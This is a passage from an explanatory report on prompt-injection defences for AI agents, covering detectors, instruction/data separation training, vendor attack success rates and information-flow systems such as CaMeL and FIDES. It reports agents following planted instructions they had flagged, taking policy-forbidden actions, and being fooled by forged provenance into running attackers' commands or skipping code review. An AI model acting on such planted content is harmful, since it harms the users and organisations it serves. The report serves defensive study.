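PhantomLint can be used without knowing how the attacker hid the text. Murray ran it on all 3,257 papers published at ICML 2025 and got three alarms, all false, a rate of about 0.09%. Murray also collected 119 real documents containing instructions to language models, mostly CVs and research papers. PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 113 documents that had one and raised no alarm on the six whose instructions were visible.

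The perfect recall is less impressive because Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for phrases typical of planted instructions, and PhantomLint searches for similar phrases. An unusually worded instruction might not trigger the comparison. A false figure or an extra quiz question would not trigger it either, since PhantomLint looks only for suspicious instructions. Li's Prism covers more of these cases by correcting the extracted text to match the page.

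PhantomLint also took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a laptop, which may be acceptable for a conference but is slow for a busy mailbox. Any tool that searches only for hidden text will miss an instruction printed in the body of a letter.

### Watching the model's internal signals

Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it processes a file, as Ye and colleagues did with their role probes. This requires access to the model's internals, so it is mainly an option for the model's developer or a company that runs an open model itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic uses such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

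Gupta and Tembey compared five ways of reading these signals in their tests on Qwen and Gemma. They measured how well each method distinguished the attacks that had succeeded, and those that had failed, from the same 1,000 harmless inputs. Two of the methods had opposite strengths:

| Method and model | AUROC for attacks that succeeded | AUROC for attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
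| PIShield, Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield is a probe trained to detect injections in an input. An obvious attack produces a strong signal, but the model may also reject it easily. PIShield may therefore flag an attack that the model has detected and will ignore, but miss a subtler one that succeeds. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, which is closer to measuring whether the attack is influencing the answer.

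A model may recognise an attack and still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model flagged that instruction when asked separately whether the page contained an attack.

Gupta and Tembey's results come from two mid-sized models and one prompt format. Because they had strengthened some of the attacks, the successful and failed attacks may differ in wording as well as outcome. They cite another 2026 study, *BASIS*, that avoids part of this problem by training one probe to detect whether an injection is present and another, trained on attack outcomes, to predict whether it will succeed. The first probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting injections but only 0.707 for predicting which would succeed. The second reached 0.953 for predicting success.

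Probes can learn shortcuts too. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other points in the same conversation. Kale and Vishwanath found that seven simple numbers, such as the length of the latest tool output and the number of messages so far, were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any information from inside the model.

Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of cases across six models when tested at the same point in the conversation without the injection. They flagged 98% when given a harmless notice formatted like an attack. Adding such examples to the training data and using a different classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications included in the training data. False alarms also stayed low in new applications, but there the improved probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard ones.

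### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if nearly everything it checks is harmless. Suppose that a company receives 10,000 emails a week and that ten of them, or one in 1,000, contain a planted instruction. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of attacks. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published a reliable figure for email. The outcome then depends on the false-alarm rate:

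| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Harmless emails flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

In general, where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate (the share of items that are attacks), the share of alarms that are real is:

rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

With a 1% false-alarm rate, an employee reviewing the flagged emails would find about 11 harmless ones for every attack, and might soon stop reading them carefully. On the web, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. If planted instructions are that rare, the same detector would flag nearly 1,400 harmless pages for each page it correctly caught.

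The base rate also affects F1. A third of the test files in *CrackedPDFs* contained an attack, and its combined detector had an F1 of 0.960. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on the imaginary mailbox, the detector would catch all ten attacks but also flag about 400 harmless emails, and its F1 would drop to about 0.05. The real result might be better, because nearly all of the detector's false alarms in the test were on the matched controls, which were harder to classify than the other harmless files.

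Long documents can also trigger more false alarms, because some scanners divide a document into short overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If each window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>402</sup>, or 98%. A detector that seems precise on short passages could therefore flag almost every long report.

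False alarms matter less if they lead to a second check instead of a blocked email. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs would need a second check if a probe served as a fast first filter for a slower detector, assuming that 1% of the outputs contained attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe sent a median of 315,000 out of every million outputs for a second check, compared with 74,000 for their improved version. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours of computing for the standard probe and 21 for the improved one.

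A stricter threshold reduced the number of checks much further. In familiar applications, the improved probe still flagged 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. That figure is more relevant for security, because missing an attack the agent would have ignored does little harm.

### Scanning as one layer of defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that defences which pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Most of the detection rates above come from fixed tests, and Liu describes the rates for the 15 detectors as upper bounds for this reason.

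But many attackers don't adapt. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were copies of a few dozen templates, and a scanner that recognises a template can catch every close copy. Scanning also helped clear known campaigns from the ClawHub skill registry. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors a useful but limited layer that can stop unsophisticated attacks. A company can add a detector without changing its agent or model, so even modest protection may be worthwhile if false alarms stay manageable.

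The other layers have to work when the scanner misses a harmful instruction. OpenAI has ChatGPT check whether it is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This check doesn't depend on recognising the instruction that caused the transfer, so it can protect the user even when the instruction looks ordinary.

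## Can a model be trained to treat file contents only as data?

OpenAI's check on outgoing information protects the user after a planted instruction has influenced ChatGPT. Developers also try to prevent that influence by training models to use a file's contents without obeying them, a goal called instruction/data separation. Training has made planted instructions work much less often, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail. For some tasks, complete separation would also be the wrong goal.

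### A score for separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model separates the two. They treat a model as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They add a small extra task, called a probe, once to the instruction and once to the data, and compare the outputs. If a model just joined its two inputs, the probe's position would make no difference and the separation would be zero.

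In one test, the instruction is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The answer, "murder", will almost certainly appear in the output if the model answers the probe and almost certainly won't if it only classifies the paragraph. Zverev and colleagues call such a word a witness. They can score a model by searching its outputs for witnesses, without access to its internals.

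For each test, let w be the witness, y<sup>I</sup> the output with the probe in the instruction, and y<sup>D</sup> the output with the probe in the data. Two scores follow:

- **Separation** = (tests where w is in y<sup>I</sup> but not in y<sup>D</sup>) ÷ (tests where w is in y<sup>I</sup>)
- **Utility** = (tests where w is in y<sup>I</sup>) ÷ (all tests)

Separation is the share of probes that a model ignores in the data, among those it follows in the instruction. If a model follows 80 of 100 probes in the instruction and 60 of those 80 in the data, its separation is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%. Its utility, the share of probes it follows in the instruction, is 80%. A second model follows only ten of the 100 probes in the instruction and one of those ten in the data. Its separation is 90% but its utility is 10%, so it rarely follows instructions in a file mainly because it rarely follows instructions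 at all.

### What the first tests found

Zverev and colleagues built a dataset of 9,160 such tests, called SEP, and ran it on nine models. They put the instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the data in the user's message. They then tried to improve the scores, first by searching for a prompt that told the model which part to treat as data, and then by further training. Results for five of the models, with separation first and utility second, were:

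| Model | No special measures | Best prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8%, 83.3% | 95.3%, 96.6% | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3%, 84.8% | 30.8%, 86.2% | 97.0%, 69.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8%, 86.0% | 49.8%, 74.0% | 98.4%, 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3%, 83.3% | 62.6%, 59.7% | 93.3%, 16.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2%, 36.7% | 92.4%, 15.3% | 95.0%, 30.1% |

The first column is somewhat unfair to the models, because their developers had trained them to answer users' messages and the test put the data in those messages. The prompts removed that ambiguity and GPT-4 improved greatly, but it still followed hundreds of probes despite the instruction to ignore them. GPT-4 had also generated much of the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

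Further training raised separation for all seven open models, to an average of 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Llama 2 stopped following most of the probes even when they were in the instruction, where it should have followed them.

Without special measures, the larger or newer model in a family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that more capable models are better at doing two tasks at once, so they both classify the paragraph and answer the question about crows. The researchers predicted that scale alone wouldn't solve the problem. The models they tested are now several generations old. Injections succeed much less often against recent models, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because developers have since trained models specifically to resist them.

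SEP also doesn't simulate an attacker. Its probes are harmless questions with one-word answers, and nobody adjusted their wording to get past a particular model. A high score is therefore evidence of how a model handles stray instructions on average, but only weak evidence of how it handles them in the worst case.

### Marking the data

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, needs no training. The harness alters the untrusted text in a way the model can detect, and the standing instructions explain what the alteration means. The harness can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between the words, or encode the whole text in a form the model can decode.

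Zverev and colleagues tried prompts of the first kind, which raised GPT-4's separation by more than 70 percentage points but did not improve Gemma 7B's. The mark only helps if the model follows the explanation. An attacker who knows the delimiters can also try to imitate them inside a file.

StruQ, another method from 2024, uses markers that a file can't imitate and trains the model to respect them:

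1. The harness puts the user's request and the file in separate sections, which begin with reserved delimiters.
2. A filter deletes any copy of those delimiters from the file.
3. The developers train the model on examples in which the data section contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

Ordinary software carries out the first two steps, as it does in a parameterised database query, but the third depends on what the model has learned from examples.

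### Preference training and ranked authority

SecAlign, from some of the same researchers, also trains on examples with an instruction planted in the data. StruQ trains the model only on the preferred answer, which does what the user asked, but SecAlign adds a rejected answer that follows the planted instruction. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely than they were before.

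The last column in the table above comes from preference training, the general technique SecAlign uses, so the loss of utility there is a warning about that technique. It doesn't measure SecAlign itself, because Zverev and colleagues used their own data and small models. Meta SecAlign later applied the approach to larger open models. In Gong and colleagues' tests, its 70-billion-parameter version resisted unrelated instructions far better than it resisted plausible wrong answers. One possible reason is that a planted, irrelevant request looks like the examples in the training data, and a wrong starting time in meeting notes doesn't.

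A real product has more than two sources of text. In 2024, OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's standing instructions above the user's and puts files, web pages and tool outputs at the bottom. The training examples contain conflicts between levels. The model learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones, and otherwise to respond as though it weren't there.

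OpenAI's Model Spec now assigns authority levels along these lines. But a model has to recognise the source of a passage before it can apply the right level, and role probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that models don't always recognise the source reliably.

Developers have since moved towards continual training against new attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI found a new class of attack on the agent in its Atlas browser through internal testing. It responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). OpenAI also said it expected prompt injection to remain a threat, so continual training is closer to patching software than to removing a flaw.

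### Giving data tokens a different form

With all of these methods, the model must still infer from context whether a word belongs to an instruction. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In an ordinary model, the word "send" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings so that they also encode whether a token belongs to an instruction.

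ASIDE rotates the embedding of every data token (the list of numbers that represents the token) by 90 degrees. It splits the list into pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train. It also preserves the relations among the data tokens, so the model can reuse what it learned about words in earlier training. A developer can convert an existing model by adding the rotation to the software that runs it, then briefly training the model on examples with labelled instructions and data.

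The researchers trained on about 52,000 ordinary examples with no attacks to isolate the effect of the rotation. They compared ASIDE with models that had the same training plus delimiters and an explanatory prompt. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separation on SEP rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, mostly with little change in utility.

Planted instructions also succeeded less often. On a set of text tasks from the BIPIA benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on one of the StruQ tests it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The size of the drop varied widely between models. On that StruQ test, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B, but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

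Two further experiments suggest that the rotation was responsible. In an ASIDE model, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly as early as the first layer, whereas in the ordinary model the two became distinguishable only after several layers. The researchers then ran 1,000 tests in which they gave the planted text the embeddings of an instruction and changed nothing else, and the model followed that text almost twice as often.

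ASIDE has an advantage over written delimiters because nothing in a file can change the label the harness gives it. But the label doesn't prevent the model's later layers from acting on a rotated instruction, and they sometimes do. Zverev and colleagues tested ASIDE only in single exchanges with fixed attacks, where the harness could always identify which text was data.

An agent may copy a sentence from a web page into its notes and read the notes a week later. The harness would then need a record that the sentence came from data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions in this way.

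### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. The most informative cards break the results down by where the attack took place and how many attempts the attacker had, as Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 does. VentureBeat reported the main figures from that card. Digital Applied (2026) drew the later figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June.

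| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

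No prompt injection attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding setting, but attacks usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. A company that had seen only the coding result could not have predicted this.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker a great deal, but less than they would have if the attempts had been independent. With independent attempts and a 17.8% chance of success on each, the attacker would succeed within 25 attempts more than 99% of the time. In about a fifth of the cases, however, all 200 attempts failed.

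Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but had a higher rate in coding. Those figures come from different cards, so the increase may reflect harder attacks as much as a weaker model. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more useful because both figures come from the same card. Fable 5's rate was about four fifths lower.

The 0.41% success rate is more reassuring if it counts scenarios than if it counts individual attempts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, the attacker failed in almost every scenario. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts at the same target would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9959<sup>200</sup>). Developers could prevent this confusion by always reporting both rates.

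Other results also suggest that models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, though they add little detail. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic also reports that its cheaper Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. Outside tests partly support these claims. In APEX-Harm, several 2026 models followed none of the instructions planted in documents and messages.

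These figures may already be out of date, because Fable has had two updates since June. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. A change in vision alone could make the model more or less likely to follow instructions in a screenshot, so Fable 5's rates shouldn't be used as estimates for Fable 5.2.

Other kinds of safety results don't show how well a model resists prompt injection either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to an agent, such as requests to help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In those cases the person giving the instruction is the problem, whereas in a prompt injection the user is honest and the planted instruction may be one that would be acceptable from the user, such as forwarding a file.

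### When the user wants the file followed

A model with a separation score of 100% would never act on anything in a file, which is the right behaviour for some products. Zverev and colleagues give the example of an email assistant with standing instructions to summarise messages and never obey requests in them. One message, an ordinary invitation to a team-building event with no attack in it, asked the reader to confirm receipt, and the assistant did. The request was meant for the human reader, so the assistant should have reported it instead.

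But another user might have wanted that reply, just as a user installing a program wants the agent to follow its README. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for agent defences, therefore includes tasks that require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that blocks every instruction in outside material would score very well on a benchmark without such tasks but fail on this one.

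The labels used by StruQ and ASIDE don't resolve this, because they apply to a whole block of text. Suppose a README has nine genuine installation steps and a tenth that sends a private file to a stranger. If the harness labels the README as data and the model follows the label, the agent can't install the program. If the harness labels it as an instruction, the tenth step has the same authority as the other nine.

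Training a model to rank sources by authority works a little better than training it to treat file contents only as data. The user ranks above the file and can permit the agent to follow the file's instructions for one purpose, such as installing software. The agent could then follow the steps that serve the installation and refuse the rest. But the model has to judge which steps those are, and an attacker can make a malicious step look like one of them.

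Models are not yet good at applying this kind of permission. In Schmotz and colleagues' tests, agents often took actions that a policy had forbidden, and explicit approval didn't make them more likely to act. Training a model to be warier of files would probably reduce forbidden actions, but it might also reduce approved ones.

### False data without an instruction

Separating instructions from data also doesn't help a model decide which data to believe, as Li's budget spreadsheet showed. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous version of this problem, in which the false data is about where something came from.

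Much of what an agent reads mixes trusted and untrusted text. In an email record, the mail service fills in the sender's address, which the agent can normally rely on, but the sender writes the body and can put anything in it. Both arrive in the context window as text. Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker can write a body that the model partly mistakes for the service's own record, so that it treats part of the body as, for example, a separate message from a trusted colleague.

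They set out the difference from ordinary injection in a simple notation. Let I be the instruction, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data, and A the attacker's text, which is really part of U:

- **Instruction injection:** the model responds roughly as it would if A were part of I.
- **Agent data injection:** the model responds roughly as it would if A were part of T.

In agent data injection, the agent goes wrong because it relies on a forged fact. It keeps working on the user's task and may follow every rule about ignoring instructions in files. Choi and colleagues classify this as a kind of indirect prompt injection, but it fits the definition used here only if the forged data also contains an instruction.

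An attacker can mislead a database about where a value ends only by using exact syntax, so programmers protect it by neutralising the few characters that matter. Language models interpret structure more loosely. Choi and colleagues found that models can mistake an inexact imitation of structural syntax for the real thing, even when the software has neutralised those characters in the usual way.

Across six models, the attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests with a common format for structured records, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests with the structure of web pages. The researchers also tested agents with leading defences, where instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases and data injection in up to 50.0%. The 50.0% figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe a typical defence, but it shows that an agent can resist nearly all instruction injection and still be highly vulnerable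 to data injection.

The attacks also worked in products. Choi and colleagues got three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click on things the attacker had chosen. They got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run an attacker's commands by making a stranger's comment on a software project appear to come from a maintainer. In another demonstration, an agent accepted a code change without reviewing it because false data made it seem already reviewed. The researchers reported these demonstrations to the companies before submitting the paper, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

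More training like StruQ or SecAlign wouldn't obviously help, because it teaches the model to ignore planted requests, and this kind of attack may not contain any. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate trusted data from untrusted data, as well as separating both from instructions.

### Is a low rate good enough?

One argument that the problem is manageable is that companies already live with imperfect defences against fraud. Staff sometimes pay a false invoice, and companies respond with training, limits and insurance, but they keep paying invoices. If a model resists planted instructions as well as a careful employee would, the same measures might be enough.

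The risk can look small for a single user. If an office agent encounters ten planted instructions a year and each has a 0.41% chance of working, the user can expect one success about every 24 years. The agent's ordinary mistakes would probably do more damage over that time. Attackers who keep reusing old templates will also succeed less often as models improve.

At the same rate, an attacker who could put one planted instruction in front of a million such agents would expect about 4,100 successes, at little cost per message. Spam and phishing have survived on the same economics. An attacker targeting one company can instead keep revising the attack, as the testers of Opus 4.6 did, until it succeeds.

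A measured rate also applies only to the attacks tested. Unlike an operating system's file permissions, a trained model's refusal depends on the wording, the setting and the kind of attack. The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 was zero in coding but more than half in a graphical interface. For Choi and colleagues' defended agents, it rose from under 1% to as much as 50% when the attack no longer needed an instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

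A low attack success rate is therefore a good argument for using an agent whose mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, such as one that drafts summaries for a person who also reads the originals. It is a poor argument for letting an agent pay suppliers or handle passwords unsupervised, because one successful attack can cost more than the agent has ever saved. In their survey of defences, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the instruction hierarchy among the measures for the prompt, and restricted privileges, human approval and sandboxing for the point at which the agent uses its tools. Those last three controls work outside the model, and better training reduces how often an attack reaches them.

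## Can records of origin replace file types as the basis for trust?

Restricted privileges, human approval and sandboxes all need a rule for which actions to stop. Chrome and Outlook base their rules on a file's type, which reveals little about what an agent might do after reading the file. Several research groups have proposed using the content's origin instead. That can mean three different questions:

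- Who made the content?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- May it direct the agent?

An agent can know who wrote a file and that nobody has changed it, and still not know whether to act on it. A supplier who sends a genuine, unaltered invoice has the right to ask for payment, but not to make the customer's agent pay without the usual checks.

### Signatures and content credentials

A digital signature can show who wrote a file and whether it has been altered. The author's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed the file and that its contents have not changed since. A certificate links the public key to a name.

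The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard that applies this method to photos, video and other media. A camera or editing program attaches signed "content credentials" to a file, which can record what produced the file and how people edited it. A reader can use them to confirm that a photo came from a certain newspaper and that nobody has changed it since.

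The credentials don't establish that the photo's caption is true, or that an agent should obey a sentence visible in the picture. An attacker can also put a valid signature on a malicious document. A missing credential isn't much of a warning either, because most legitimate files don't have one.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar distinction about agents. A valid credential may let an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish what the agent is allowed to do there.

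### Signed skills and signed prompts

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list signatures among the defences against tampering with plug-ins and tool descriptions. Signatures would fill a gap for skill files, since no skill marketplace linked skills to a verified identity when attackers flooded ClawHub. Verified signatures would make it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name, and would let users detect changes that someone else made to a skill after its release.

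But signatures would have given little protection against the money-radar skill, because its publisher wrote the harmful instructions and could have signed them. The publisher could also have changed the list of recommended products without invalidating the signature, because the list was outside the skill file.

The signature on an Office macro establishes who signed it, but permission to run comes from the computer's list of trusted publishers. A list of trusted skill authors could work the same way. Ideally, it would also limit what each skill may do, so that a skill for editing slides couldn't upload files just because its author was on the list.

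*Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024) proposed something similar for users' commands. Software replaces an authorised user's sensitive commands with coded versions that outsiders can't produce, and the model learns to act only on those. If the model checks the commands, the protection still depends on its training. Ordinary software could check a signature exactly, but that wouldn't help with a request such as "pay the invoice in this file". The user can sign the request, but the amount and the account number come from a file the user didn't write.

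### Labelling every value

The Mark of the Web is a better model for this problem than a signature. The receiving computer adds the mark, so the sender doesn't have to cooperate, and the text of a file can't change it.

However, the label is attached to the file, so when an agent extracts an account number from a downloaded invoice, the number has no label, and a payment tool that receives it can't determine where it came from. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend provenance labels for outside content that a model retrieves, but the model may ignore a label that is only more text in its context window.

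Information-flow control goes further by having software outside the model label each piece of data, pass the label on to anything derived from it, and check the labels before the agent acts. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s to keep programs from leaking secrets. For agents, they also use it to keep untrusted data from influencing important actions.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, is the best-known system of this kind. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models, one that can use tools and another that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the new system works:

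1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan for it as a short program in a restricted version of Python. It never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and stores the results of each tool call in variables.
3. If the program needs a detail from a piece of text, such as an address, it asks a "quarantined" model. This model reads the text but has no tools, and it has to return its answer in a set form.
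4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

Willison's original design had the two models but not the labels. If a user asked the agent to send Bob a document at the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who could edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own. The plan would stay the same, but the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL's labels and policy checks guard against this.

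### An invoice with a new bank account

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a paper supplier's July invoice, saved as july.txt. The invoice is for £1,840 and says that the supplier has moved to a new bank. A fraudster has broken into the supplier's email and added the new account number. The privileged model, which hasn't seen the invoice, writes a four-step plan: read the file, extract the amount, extract the account number, and make the payment.

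| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and the file name | The employee's request | Trusted |
| The text of the invoice | The file | Untrusted |
| £1,840 | The quarantined model's reading of the text | Untrusted |
| The new account number | The quarantined model's reading of the text | Untrusted |

The company's policy requires a trusted account number for every payment. The interpreter therefore stops at the fourth step, before the payment tool runs. A more convincing invoice would not change this, because the label doesn't depend on the invoice's wording or the quarantined model's output.

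The interpreter labels the text as untrusted because the file-reading tool returned it, whatever the file's extension. It would do the same for a PDF, a Word document or a scanned letter. If the fraudster had also added an instruction to forward other suppliers' invoices, the agent would not have forwarded them, because the plan has no step for forwarding anything.

The interpreter would also stop the payment if the supplier really had changed banks. It can't distinguish an honest change from a fraudulent one, so a person has to decide. It could prompt the employee, but the employee might read the same invoice and approve the fraud. A better plan would take the account number from the company's own supplier records, which the policy treats as trusted. The agent could then pay the old account while someone phones the supplier to ask about the new one. The amount would still be untrusted, so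 the company might require it to match a purchase order.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Some later tests found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with two newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with both models. They also cite a test on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed only seven with its checks on.

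These results don't necessarily contradict the 77%, which was measured on all of AgentDojo with a different model. Sixteen tasks is also a small sample. But banking is where an attacker could do the most damage, and several of the banking tasks, like the invoice example, require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on it. The policy blocks those payments by design, whether or not there has been an attack.

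In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with no security policies, so any loss in task completion came from its fixed plans and its division into two models. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a lead agent delegates technical work to four others, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

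Most of these failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a table empty can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent can only take steps its program already allows. In some cases an agent asked for data on one period, received data on another, and continued without detecting the mismatch. Stronger models write plans that anticipate more of these problems, so these failures may continue to decline. The burden of the policy checks won't shrink in the same way, because a better plan can't make an invoice trustworthy.

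### Letting some untrusted data through

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which can relabel a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, a step they call endorsement. The model has to write any endorsement into the plan before it reads anything untrusted, so a planted instruction can't add one. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. When the researchers removed endorsement in runs with the two other models they tested, completion fell by 10 to 12.5 percentage points.

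Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks were repeats of a single case, which closely resembles the invoice. The user asked the agent to make a payment as a text file instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the file and paid the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues had found the same case in their tests and considered it outside the threats that CaMeL is meant to stop.

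If a user tells an agent to do whatever a file says, the file has the user's authority. A record of the file's origin can then help only if someone checks that the file came from the right source. Without endorsement, the checks blocked this attack, but they also blocked the legitimate version of the task.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can lose track of its labels, since in certain programs an untrusted value counted as trusted once it was placed inside a longer piece of text. Secrets could also leak through which steps a program skipped or whether the policy had blocked an earlier attempt. The researchers proved that their own system tracks labels correctly and checked the proofs by computer. The proofs assume that whoever builds the tools labels the sources correctly.

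### Microsoft's FIDES

Microsoft's version is FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

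- **Integrity:** T combined with U gives U.
- **Confidentiality:** {Ana, Ben, Carla} combined with {Ben, Carla, Dev} gives {Ben, Carla}.

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted report is therefore untrusted. If the two reports have the readers shown above, the agent may send the summary only to Ben and Carla.

FIDES can plan as it works, whereas CaMeL has to fix its whole plan in advance. FIDES normally hides untrusted results from the planning model, which refers to them by name, but the model can load one into its context window. From then on, everything in that window counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks actions such as payments. Alternatively, the planning model can have a second, isolated model read the result and return a very limited answer. For example, the answer to whether an email contains a meeting request can be restricted to yes or no, which leaves an attacker almost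 no room for an instruction. A company can choose a policy that lets such answers influence actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older model. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The difference between the two agents was in how much ordinary work they could still do:

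| Tasks completed, with no attack | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four kinds of work, while FIDES completed 50%. The drop was partly because GPT-4o had trouble with hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. But many of the banking failures were by design. The agent read a file, its context became untrusted, and the policy blocked the payment requested in the file.

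### Counting approvals as well as tasks

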